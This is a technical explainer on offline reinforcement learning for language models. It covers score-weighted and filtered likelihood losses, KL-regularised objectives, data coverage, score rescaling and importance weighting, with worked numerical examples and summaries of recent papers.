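# Offline reinforcement learning for language models: training on a fixed dataset of scored text

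## What it means to train on a fixed set of scored text

Offline reinforcement learning methods train a language model on a fixed collection of texts, each with a numerical score. The model generates no new text during training. The scores may come from users who rated a chatbot's replies, from a program that ran tests on code, or from a second model built to predict what people like. Developers use these methods to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

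Offline reinforcement learning trains a model on a fixed collection of scored texts. Ordinary supervised training also uses a fixed collection, but it trains the model to imitate every text, good or bad. The reinforcement learning behind most chat assistants uses scores, but the model has to write new answers throughout training, and each one must be scored.

### From probabilities to scored records

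A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and from the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these next-token probabilities. If a three-token answer has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer as a whole has probability 0.36. Products over hundreds of tokens become extremely small, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

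log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T|x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that chooses actions. Here the policy is the model in training.

Maximum-likelihood training, the standard way to train a language model, adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the sum of log π(y|x) over the dataset. Each step raises the probability of the tokens that occur in the data and lowers the probability of others, since probabilities must add up to one. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the trained model matches the distribution that produced the data. If 30% of the recorded answers to a prompt are wrong in the same way, the model will give that wrong answer about 30% of the time.

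A score gives training a reason to depart from those proportions. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, describe the data as triplets of a prompt x, a response y and a numerical score r, which might be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The responses came from some behaviour policy, which could be people, an older model or a mixture, and the trainer may not know which. The aim is now a policy with a higher expected score than the data. This is harder than imitation because it requires predicting what would happen if the policy acted differently. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can only beat its data by acting differently from it, while most machine-learning tools assume that a model will meet the same distribution in use as in training.

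### Offline, off-policy and online

In online reinforcement learning, the current policy generates the data for its own next update. Off-policy methods, more broadly, can learn from actions that a different policy chose. A typical off-policy algorithm keeps a growing buffer of old experience. Offline learning is the extreme case, in which the dataset stays fixed after it is collected. Levine and colleagues note that any off-policy algorithm could in principle run offline, but that many of them work poorly without new data.

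For language models, the difference between offline and online training can be a matter of degree. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how many training steps passed before the copy of the model that writes the responses received the latest weights. Training is fully online if the copy is updated after every step, and offline if it is never updated, since every response then comes from the starting model. Their main loss was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of a better and a worse response. On the mathematics benchmark Math500, the starting model scored 47.4% and offline DPO 53.7%. Updating the copy every 100 steps gave 58.9%, and fully online training did no better. The gap was wider on open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval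 2.0, where a judge model compares answers, offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons, DPO with updates every ten steps won 81.6%, and fully online DPO won 83.1%.

These figures come from one small model and one pairwise loss, so the gap may be a different size for losses that use the scores themselves. Still, they show that stale data can make results much worse even when the model's starting version wrote all of it. But offline training needs no system for generating and scoring text during the run, and it can use responses that would be expensive to collect again.

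### One action or many

There are two common ways to define an action when applying reinforcement learning to text. The first treats the whole response as a single action. The model receives a prompt, picks one response from an enormous number of possibilities, and gets a score. Researchers call a problem with a single decision a bandit, or a contextual bandit when the right choice depends on something like a prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this single-action approach as the usual set-up for training on human feedback. The second treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state.

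Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain why treating a whole response as a single action loses little. When a language model emits a token, the next state is simply the old text with that token added, whereas a robot that moves its arm may get an unexpected result. The only randomness comes from the model's own choices, so the whole sequence can count as one choice. The argument is weaker when some of the text comes from outside the model, such as a user's reply or the output of a software tool.

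When a loss multiplies log π(y|x) by a weight, the two views give the same gradient as long as every token gets the same weight, because log π(y|x) is a sum over tokens. The gradients differ when tokens in the same response get different weights. Choosing those weights requires an estimate of how promising each partial text is, which a value function provides.

In the token view, errors can also compound when the data is fixed. Suppose a model learns by imitating perfect examples and errs with probability ε at each step on texts like those examples. One error can lead to a partial text unlike anything in the data, where further errors are more likely. Levine and colleagues cite a worst-case result in which the expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow as H²ε, but only as Hε if the learner can collect correct labels for the states it reaches. Ignoring constants, H = 100 and ε = 0.001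 give 10 expected mistakes in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The result concerns imitation rather than learning from scores, and real models often recover from errors, so it indicates a risk but doesn't predict how many mistakes a given model will make.

### The common weighted loss

The simplest offline losses share one form:

L(π) = − Σ f(x, y) · g(r) · log π(y|x)

The sum runs over the records in the dataset. The filter f is 1 for records to keep and 0 for records to drop, and g is a function of the score. Setting both to 1 everywhere gives maximum likelihood. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of using scores in training, two of which fit this form. In one, f is 0 for every document whose average score falls below a threshold. In the other, g(r) = exp(r/β), so the weight grows exponentially with the score,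 and the constant β sets how steeply. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) uses an exponential weight to train a controller that decides when a language-model agent should look something up, check its work or submit. It first subtracts the average score for the same task from each score, which turns the score into an advantage.

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A to D. The reference model, which is the model that training starts from, gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their scores are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so the best answer, D, is also the least likely. The reference model's average score is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.39.

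Let μ(y|x) be the share of each answer in the data, and let w(y) = μ(y|x) · f(x, y) · g(r). For this prompt the loss is −Σ w(y) log π(y|x). At the minimum, moving an infinitesimal amount of probability from one answer to another leaves the loss unchanged, so w(y)/π(y|x) must be the same for every answer with positive weight. The best policy is therefore proportional to μ · f · g. If the data come from the reference model and the filter keeps only scores above 0.5, C and D remain, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. D is still less likely than C despite its higher score, because filtering doesn't change the relative proportions of the answers it keeps. The calculation assumes that g is never negative. With a negative weight the loss has no minimum, since log π falls without limit as π approaches zero.

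Other losses use the scores differently. Korbak and colleagues also tested an unlikelihood loss, which adds a term in log(1 − π) for the tokens of low-scored passages, and conditional training, which adds a marker for the score to the text. Richemond and colleagues replace the weighting with a squared error between the score and a log-probability ratio. DPO compares two responses at a time.

To use continuous scores, a loss needs a gradient that depends on the size of the score, and it must accept a single scored response as a complete training example. DPO meets neither requirement. In the running example, it treats "D is better than A" and "D is better than C" as the same kind of label, though the first gap is 0.8 and the second is 0.2. REBEL, which fits differences between scores, does use their size but still requires two responses to the same prompt. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*,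 Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) also object that a pairwise loss can reduce the probability of one of the responses even when both are better than what the model now writes.

A filter f doesn't have to be differentiable, because its values are fixed before training begins and the optimiser differentiates only log π. It can also be slow, because it runs only once per record. The filter can therefore be a person reading each answer, a test suite that takes an hour, or a lookup in a list of banned sources. In online training, it would have to run on every new response, so its speed would limit the whole process.

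### Expected score and distance from the reference model

The weighted loss specifies how to use a dataset but not which policy would be ideal. The policy with the highest expected score is a poor choice, because in the example it would answer D every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would occur even with a perfect score and unlimited exploration, because the objective penalises any probability on an answer that is not the best. They concede that in a task such as translation one may want only the best output, but argue that the full distribution is still worth keeping, because it allows one to measure the model's uncertainty and because its single most likely output is often of poor quality.

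The usual remedy charges the policy for moving away from the reference model:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over responses drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in nats how far one distribution is from another: KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The constant β, often called the temperature, is the penalty per nat. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to raise the score.

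This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. Write both terms as one sum over responses and take out the factor −β:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y|x) · { log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β }

Now define Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), the partition function, and let

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Division by Z makes these numbers add up to one, so π* is a proper distribution. Taking its logarithm gives log π_ref + r/β = log π* + log Z, and substituting this into the sum yields

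J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments agree, so π* is the unique maximum. For the four answers it looks like this:

| | Score | π_ref | π*, β = 1 | π*, β = 0.5 | π*, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.287 | 0.190 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.300 | 0.291 | 0.260 | 0.016 |
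| C | 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.262 | 0.315 | 0.209 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.774 |
| Expected score | | 0.390 | 0.472 | 0.555 | 0.849 |
| KL from π_ref (nats) | | 0 | 0.042 | 0.166 | 1.541 |

At β = 0.1, the objective at π* is 0.849 − 0.1 × 1.541 = 0.695. A policy that always answers D has a higher expected score, 0.9, but its KL divergence from the reference is log 10 = 2.303 nats, which lowers its objective to 0.670. Adding a constant to all four scores multiplies both the numerator of π* and its normalizer Z by the same factor, so π* depends only on the differences between scores.

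Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If the evidence is binary, the posterior is the reference model restricted to acceptable texts, which is the distribution filtering is meant to produce. The formula also connects the objective to the weighted loss. When the data is sampled from the reference model and g(r) = exp(r/β), the loss's minimiser μ · g, once normalised, is exactly π*. With data from any other source, the same weights multiply that source's distribution instead.

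With four answers, Z is a short sum, but for a real prompt it includes a term for every possible text. Much of the difference between losses is in how they estimate, cancel or avoid Z.

### Coverage

The table requires scores for all four responses, but a dataset contains scores only for the responses its behaviour policy produced. If that policy is the reference model and the dataset holds ten answers to the prompt, the chance that D is missing is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If D's probability were one in a thousand, the chance would be 99%.

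The effect of leaving D out of the data depends on the loss. Training with exponential weights at β = 0.1 on A, B and C in their usual proportions gives C about 93% of the probability and D none, for an expected score of 0.68 instead of 0.85. Richemond and colleagues prove that their squared-error loss has a unique optimum if the data and the reference model can produce the same responses. Without D in the data, that condition fails, and many policies have zero loss, including one that never answers D and one that answers D 77% of the time. In a real network, the probability of D would then depend on how the network generalises from the other answers, not on D's score of 0.9.

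Theorists measure the problem with a ratio. For data that the reference model generated, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) defines C as the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. In the running example C is 1.6 at β = 1 and 7.7 at β = 0.1, so the same data covers π* less well when optimisation is stronger. The paper's algorithm averages the observed scores of each response, subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the response appears more often, and puts the result into the formula for π*. With S prompts, A possible responses and n records, the shortfall from the optimum is of order SAC/(βn) when β is large, so four times the data cuts it to a quarter. When β is small, the shortfall is of order √(SAC/n), and four times the data only halves it.

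Ji and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match these rates up to logarithmic factors. The bounds hold for every algorithm, so no choice of loss can do substantially better in the worst case. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) had already shown that coverage of the optimal policy is both necessary and sufficient for near-optimal offline learning under this objective. The worst case is severe because Ji and colleagues assume that each response reveals nothing about the others, and the number of possible responses, A, is enormous for text. Language models do learn about a response from similar ones, which is why offline training on text works.

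Some losses need more coverage than this minimum. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail unless the reference model gives reasonable probability to every response any policy might produce. Coverage of the policies near the reference model is enough for a procedure that learns a scoring model from the same fixed data and then trains online against it. The requirements differ because the penalty term, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is an average over responses drawn from π. Online training can draw those responses and measure the penalty, but an offline loss has only the dataset, so DPO can end up with a policy whose divergence from the reference model is infinite. Song and colleagues also show that, under suitable assumptions about how the model generalises, DPO can find the best response even if the data never contained it, but without such assumptions it can raise the probability of a bad one.

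When a model generates its own training data, the coverage of that data depends on the text the model was pretrained on. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how often a response drawn from the original data is at least N times less likely under the model than under the data distribution. Such responses are likely to be missing from N samples. The paper proves that maximum-likelihood training tends to keep these responses rare, but the model can inherit only the coverage that its corpus had. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's KL divergence from the data kept falling. The checkpoint with the lowest loss is therefore not always the best one for collecting a dataset that should contain at least one good answer per prompt.

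## Scoring the data and choosing a filter

A dataset that contains good answers helps only if the trainer can identify them. Before choosing a loss, the trainer has to decide what produces the scores, how much text each score covers, and which examples to keep.

### Where scores come from

The most direct scorer is a program that checks the response, for example by running a test suite on submitted code or comparing a final number with the known answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that such programs avoid the cost and noise of human judgement. But these programs require a known answer or an exact specification, and they usually check only the end result.

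Tests are also sometimes wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks in which hidden tests decide whether a model's patch fixes a bug. Two language models judged every relevant test, and a suspected error counted only if running code reproduced it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a correct fix, for example because the test required an exact message that wasn't in the bug report. The tests also accepted incorrect fixes, and of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26% were wrong.

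When no test exists, the score can come from a reward model, which is trained to predict how good a response is. The training data is often pairs of responses in which people preferred y⁺ to y⁻. The usual loss is −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where R is the model's score for a response to prompt x and σ converts the difference into a probability. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves this loss unchanged, so training doesn't fix the zero point for each prompt. A score of 0.5 may mean a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another. Reward models that learn from absolute ratings avoid this problem, but Liu and colleagues find that many reward models of all kinds become less reliable on unfamiliar subjects and formats.

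A general-purpose language model can also judge text against a written scale. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns web documents into questions and answers, has a small judge model rate each pair from 1 to 5, and keeps the pairs rated 4 or 5. For very large collections, developers often use a classifier, a model that takes little compute to run and estimates the probability that a text belongs to a category. A toxicity score of 0.9 from a classifier means that the text is probably toxic, not that it is extremely toxic. Human ratings come closest to what users want, but they are expensive, so teams often use them only to check an automatic scorer.

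### How much text each score covers

Suppose a document has nine harmless sentences scored 1 and one abusive sentence scored 0. Its average is 0.9, so it passes most thresholds, and the model learns the abusive sentence too. Taking the lowest sentence score would remove the whole document, including nine sentences worth keeping. Scoring smaller units allows a third option, which is to keep the text but train on only part of it:

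L(π) = − Σ_t f_t · log π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

Here f_t is 1 for tokens to learn and 0 for tokens to skip. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered pretraining data to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. They varied the classifier's threshold so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model on each version. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder left the model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. The factor for document filtering was about 30.

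For agents, the natural small unit is a step, such as one edit or one command. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) started with 5,000 recorded runs that had fixed a software bug and 5,000 that had not. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on all of them solved 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs. Training on only the successful runs gave 30.9%. The best result, 32.2%, came from keeping all the runs but not training on the steps in failed runs that a critic model had marked as harmful.

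On 444 hand-labelled steps, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. When Slinko and colleagues also applied it to runs that had passed their tests, the result fell to 29.4%, possibly because it removed many useful steps. Step scores are also hard to define. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) give 0.5 instead of 0 to a data-analysis step that fails in a correctable way, because an agent often learns what a file contains by guessing a wrong column name and reading the error message.

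Scoring the whole trajectory avoids these judgements but gives every step the same credit. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), Cook, Antognini and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher model. They kept the conversations that reached a correct answer and trained the model on its own turns, including any wrong attempts that came before the right one. On problems whose details arrive over several turns, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 67.1%, while online training on the same kind of conversation reached 69.9%.

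### Clipping, ranking and normalising

Raw scores often need rescaling, and each rescaling method loses some of their information. The table shows four methods applied to the running example, with one copy of each answer.

| | Raw score | Clipped at 0.7 | Pairwise wins | Minus the mean | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.425 | −1.40 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.125 | −0.41 |
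| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.175 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.375 | 1.24 |

Clipping limits the influence of extreme scores, which helps if they are mostly errors. Here it also gives C and D the same score. Ranking keeps the order but makes every gap the same size. It suits scorers that can only compare two responses. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled five responses per prompt, had a model judge all ten pairs, and counted each response's wins.

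Subtracting the prompt's average removes differences in difficulty between prompts, along with the arbitrary zero point of a reward model trained on pairs. Standardising also divides by the standard deviation s, which is 0.303 for the scores in the table. A second prompt whose four answers score 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.09 would get the same standardised scores, even though all its answers are poor. If the loss uses exponential weights, dividing by s also changes the temperature from β to sβ, so a prompt with nearly equal scores gets much stronger optimisation. When all the scores are equal, s is zero and the standardised scores are undefined.

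### Training on what passes

Filtered likelihood training sets g(r) = 1 in the common weighted loss, so it is maximum likelihood training on the examples that pass the filter f. With a threshold τ, f is 1 for scores of at least τ and 0 otherwise.

Cook and colleagues classify this as a form of offline reinforcement learning, and Korbak and colleagues included it in their comparison. As before, the best policy keeps the passing answers in their original proportions.

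If the data come from the reference model and a share p of its responses passes, each passing answer becomes 1/p times as likely. The log-ratio inside the KL divergence is then log(1/p) for every answer the new policy gives, so the divergence itself is log(1/p). In the running example:

| Threshold | Answers kept | Share kept | Average score | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0 |
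| 0.3 | B, C, D | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | C, D | 0.3 | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | D | 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.30 |

Raising the threshold therefore works much like lowering β, in that it increases the average score and moves the policy further from the reference model. But filtering raises the score less for the same divergence. At a threshold of 0.5, C and D get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, for an average score of 0.77. The ideal policy π* with the same divergence of 1.20 nats has an average score of 0.81, because it favours D over C. Filtering ignores score differences above the threshold, so it discards an answer scored 0.49 but treats answers scored 0.51 and 0.99 the same.

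Scoring errors therefore matter most for answers whose true scores are near the threshold. Suppose the scorer adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the dataset holds many copies of each answer. B, whose true score is 0.4, passes a threshold of 0.5 about 16% of the time. Since B is more common than C or D, it makes up 14% of the kept data, and the average true score of that data drops from 0.77 to 0.72. The same errors almost never change whether A or D is kept.

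### Choosing the rule

An absolute threshold makes sense when a score means the same thing everywhere, such as whether a test was passed. A percentile threshold instead fixes how much data is kept, so the quality of that data depends on the original collection, and the top 10% of a bad collection may still be bad.

Both rules can apply to the whole dataset or within each prompt. A global threshold of 0.5 would drop the second prompt above entirely. Keeping the top half of each prompt's answers would retain it, but would train the model on answers that score 0.07 and 0.09. One compromise is to choose the best answer for each prompt and discard it if its score falls below a minimum. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) uses this rule for written reasoning in a recommendation system. It selects the reasoning that makes the correct item most probable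 and rejects it if the model would predict the item just as well without it.

The score can measure something other than quality, such as safety, length or efficiency. A safety filter usually has to accept more false alarms, because missing one dangerous passage can matter more than losing several harmless ones. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still remove medical ability effectively if they lowered its threshold and used enough pretraining compute. For each question given to a web-search agent, *SlimSearcher* (2026) keeps the correct run that used the fewest tool calls and tokens. A limit on response length can also filter by length unintentionally, because counting cut-off answers as wrong removes long correct solutions.

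Several filters together can remove far more data than intended. Three independent filters that each keep half the data leave one eighth of it, which corresponds to a divergence of 2.08 nats.

The trainer must also choose the number of epochs, or passes over the kept data. If 30% of the data remains, three passes take about as much compute as one pass over the full set, but each pass pushes the model closer to the exact wording of a smaller collection. Cook and colleagues trained for one epoch. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tried two, four and eight epochs at three learning rates and picked the combination that did best on separate validation problems, which is safer than reusing a number from another dataset.

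### Hard prompts

Filtering for correctness keeps more answers to easy prompts than to hard ones, because the model solves hard ones less often. Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and kept the 7,961 distinct correct ones. Only 595 of these came from the 34 hard problems, and five problems had no correct answers. Fine-tuning on the kept answers changed test accuracy from 67.3% to 69.6%, an increase too small to distinguish from noise. GRPO, an online method that compares several new answers to each prompt, reached 78.8% with the same number of sampled answers, and most of its gain came from hard problems.

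One remedy is to collect more attempts at harder problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes sampling in rounds of 2, 10 and 100 attempts, with the larger rounds reserved for these problems. Another remedy is to cap the number of answers kept per prompt, so that easy prompts don't dominate.

Many pipelines do the opposite and deliberately drop the hardest prompts. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), on training models for robots, excludes every prompt that the model never gets right and keeps only some of those it always gets right. The evidence for such rules is weak. When Chaudhry kept only the 73 problems that the base model sometimes solved, accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with all 100. Rerunning an evaluation on another machine could shift results by up to 2.3 points, so he concludes only that the selection did not help. Mixing difficulties did help, by 3.7 points over using easy problems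 alone.

A prompt that the model never solves may also have a faulty test. In the SWE-Gym audit, 74% of never-solved tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of sometimes-solved tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on equal-sized task sets. Training on audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. Replacing the never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones gave no such gain. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails, so the labelling errors that mattered were in the sometimes-solved tasks. The same is probably true offline, because a model trained on filtered data also learns nothing from a prompt with no passing answer, but the experiment tested only online training.

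### Does dropping data help?

The best recent evidence for dropping examples comes from a method that uses no quality score. In *TailSFT* (August 2026), Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues assume the data is good and stop training on responses the model has already learned. They record the loss on each response before training, then at every step leave out the fraction of the batch whose loss has fallen most. Unlike a score threshold, this filter can drop different responses as training proceeds.

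The aim is to preserve coverage for later online training, measured by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. On a graph puzzle with eight valid routes, ordinary fine-tuning was best at pass@1, but all three filters tested beat it at pass@8: one with a fixed loss threshold, one that drops the lowest-loss responses in each batch, and TailSFT. Malladi and colleagues also prove that a well-tuned filter based on loss reduction covers the ideal policy at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning or any fixed loss threshold, assuming that policy is the starting model restricted to rewarded responses.

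They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 on mathematics and code. Across 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15, with the largest gain from 24.2% to 41.0%. Pass@1 fell in nine, by up to 2.8 points. After GRPO, however, models that started from TailSFT had higher pass@1 in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. The method is therefore most attractive when online training will follow, and much less so for a model that will answer once and receive no further training.

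Malladi and colleagues also offer a way to predict when TailSFT will work. They compare the base model with an ordinary fine-tuned one and estimate how much fine-tuning lowered pass@16 on some problems and raised it on others. In the 11 settings where the losses were larger, TailSFT improved pass@16 on those problems in ten and left it about the same in one.

Two studies of generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a score, found that unfiltered data worked better. Qiu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score the steps of data-analysis agents and tested three filters on its training data. Each version of the model then chose the best of N solutions to each task in the DABStep benchmark. At N = 16, the version trained on unfiltered data chose correct solutions for 40.9% of the 450 tasks, and the filtered versions for 39.3% to 40.0%, a difference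 of four to seven tasks. At N = 4, one of the filtered versions did better than the unfiltered one, with 38.0% against 37.1%. Qiu and colleagues had also already removed problems on which the sampled solutions agreed, even from the "unfiltered" data.

They attribute the result to a loss of diversity, because the filters removed unusual but informative steps. A scoring model needs examples of bad work to learn to recognise it. A policy trained by maximum likelihood on the same examples would learn to produce bad work, as the lower result for unfiltered coding runs in Slinko and colleagues' experiment suggests.

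The other study, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, is harder to explain away. They trained their reward model to imitate written assessments from a larger model. They report that training on all the assessments worked better than dropping those whose verdict disagreed with the human label, so even assessments with wrong conclusions seem to have been useful to imitate. But they give no figures for this comparison.

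### Checks before training

A histogram of the scores shows how many examples lie close to the threshold, where small scoring errors change whether an example is kept. Each data source should have its own histogram, because the appropriate threshold can differ between sources. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a filter for prompts that leak information, with thresholds that ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 across four datasets and were set so that almost no well-made prompts would fail.

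The next numbers to calculate are the share of responses kept for each prompt and the number of prompts with none left. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a filter that kept at most one of eight responses per prompt left 1,940 examples from 6,000 prompts, so it removed about two thirds of the prompts. Comparing the lost prompts with the remaining ones by topic, length and difficulty shows which kinds of prompts the model will no longer be trained on.

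Finally, someone should read a random sample from both sides of the threshold, without seeing which side each example came from. Reading only the kept examples would miss good text that the filter threw away. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports a check on 100 agent runs drawn before filtering, in which a second model agreed with the judge on 91% of decisions. However, two models can make the same mistakes, and some text that looks fine to any reader can still teach bad behaviour. Qiu and colleagues compared their scorer with people on 100 examples and found 86% agreement. With only 100 examples, the true figure could easily be seven points higher or lower, so a filter that removes only a few percent of the data needs a larger sample, with extra examples from near the threshold.

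## Weighting examples by their scores

A filter treats a response that barely passes the same as an excellent one. The common weighted loss preserves this difference if g increases with the score. The simplest choice is g(r) = r, which makes the loss −Σ r · log π(y|x), so a response that scores 0.8 has twice the weight of one that scores 0.4.

### A lower bound on the expected score

Imitating good examples more strongly sounds sensible, but the aim is a high expected score, and the loss contains no expected score. An inequality connects the two. Let μ be the behaviour policy, and suppose it gives some probability to every response the trained model might give. Let w be the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x). The expected score of the trained model is then an average over the data:

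E_π[r] = E_μ[w · r]

For any positive w, w ≥ 1 + log w, with equality only at w = 1. If no score is negative, multiplying both sides by r preserves the inequality, so

E_π[r] ≥ E_μ[r · (1 + log w)] = E_μ[r · log π(y|x)] + constant

The constant depends on the data but not on π, so maximising the score-weighted likelihood maximises a lower bound on the expected score. This result is old in reinforcement learning, and Qin and Springenberg (2025) apply it to fine-tuning language models in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. If every score is 0 or 1, weighting by score is the same as keeping only the examples that score 1, so training on the filtered data maximises a lower bound on the pass rate.

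At π = μ the floor equals the expected score, so any policy whose floor is above the data's average score must have an expected score above that average too. In the running example, with data from the reference model, weighting by the raw scores gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.10, 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23. The floor rises from 0.39 to 0.50, and the expected score rises from 0.39 to 0.59. In general, fitting these weights exactly raises the expected score by the variance of the scores divided by their mean, which in this example is 0.079/0.39, or about 0.20.

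The floor becomes less informative as the model moves away from the behaviour policy. When a response becomes twice as likely, the floor uses a factor of 1.69 instead of 2, and when it becomes ten times as likely, the floor uses 3.30 instead of 10. A policy that answers D 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has an expected score of 0.885 but a floor of −0.38, because the logarithm heavily penalises taking probability away from any answer with a positive score. Weighted likelihood therefore never finds this policy, although it is much better than the one it does find.

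The exact gradient of the expected score is E_μ[w · r · ∇log π], and the gradient of the weighted likelihood is the same without w. If training starts from the behaviour policy, w is 1 and the first step is the same for both. Later, the exact gradient puts more weight on responses that have become more likely, while weighted likelihood keeps pulling every response with a positive score back towards its share in the data.

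### Putting the ratio back

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy pulls each equally often, so the successful pulls include twice as many right as left. A model trained on the successful pulls therefore pulls right two thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6, whereas always pulling right would get 1.

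The filter fails here because success is partly luck. If a given response always received the same score, either 0 or 1, a model that fitted the filtered data exactly would always pass. For language models, luck affects the score when a guess happens to match the right answer, the scorer makes a mistake, or an agent's tools behave unpredictably.

Their fix, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, multiplies each kept example by q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where q is a recent copy of the model in training. The same inequality, applied to π/q instead of π/μ, gives a lower bound on the expected score that is exact when π = q, so updating q during training keeps the bound close to the current model's expected score. If the model fits the data fully between updates, the probability of pulling the right lever rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, and approaches 1. The method needs no failed examples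 because it uses the rate at which the reference policy pulled each lever. Comparing that rate with the lever's share of the successes shows which lever fails more often.

With continuous scores, each full round multiplies every answer's probability by its score again. In the running example, D's probability would be 23% after one round, 35% after two and 86% after ten. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref · r^k. The formula for π* gives the same result with a score of log r and a temperature of 1/k. Unless something stops the updates, the policy eventually collapses onto one answer, as it does when the expected score is maximised directly.

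Long responses also make the ratio unstable. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response as a whole becomes about 21,000 times more likely. Qin and Springenberg therefore limit the ratio for each token before combining them. They give the limits as 0.2 and 1.8, but apply them to the ratio in one formula and to its logarithm in another. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check their published code.

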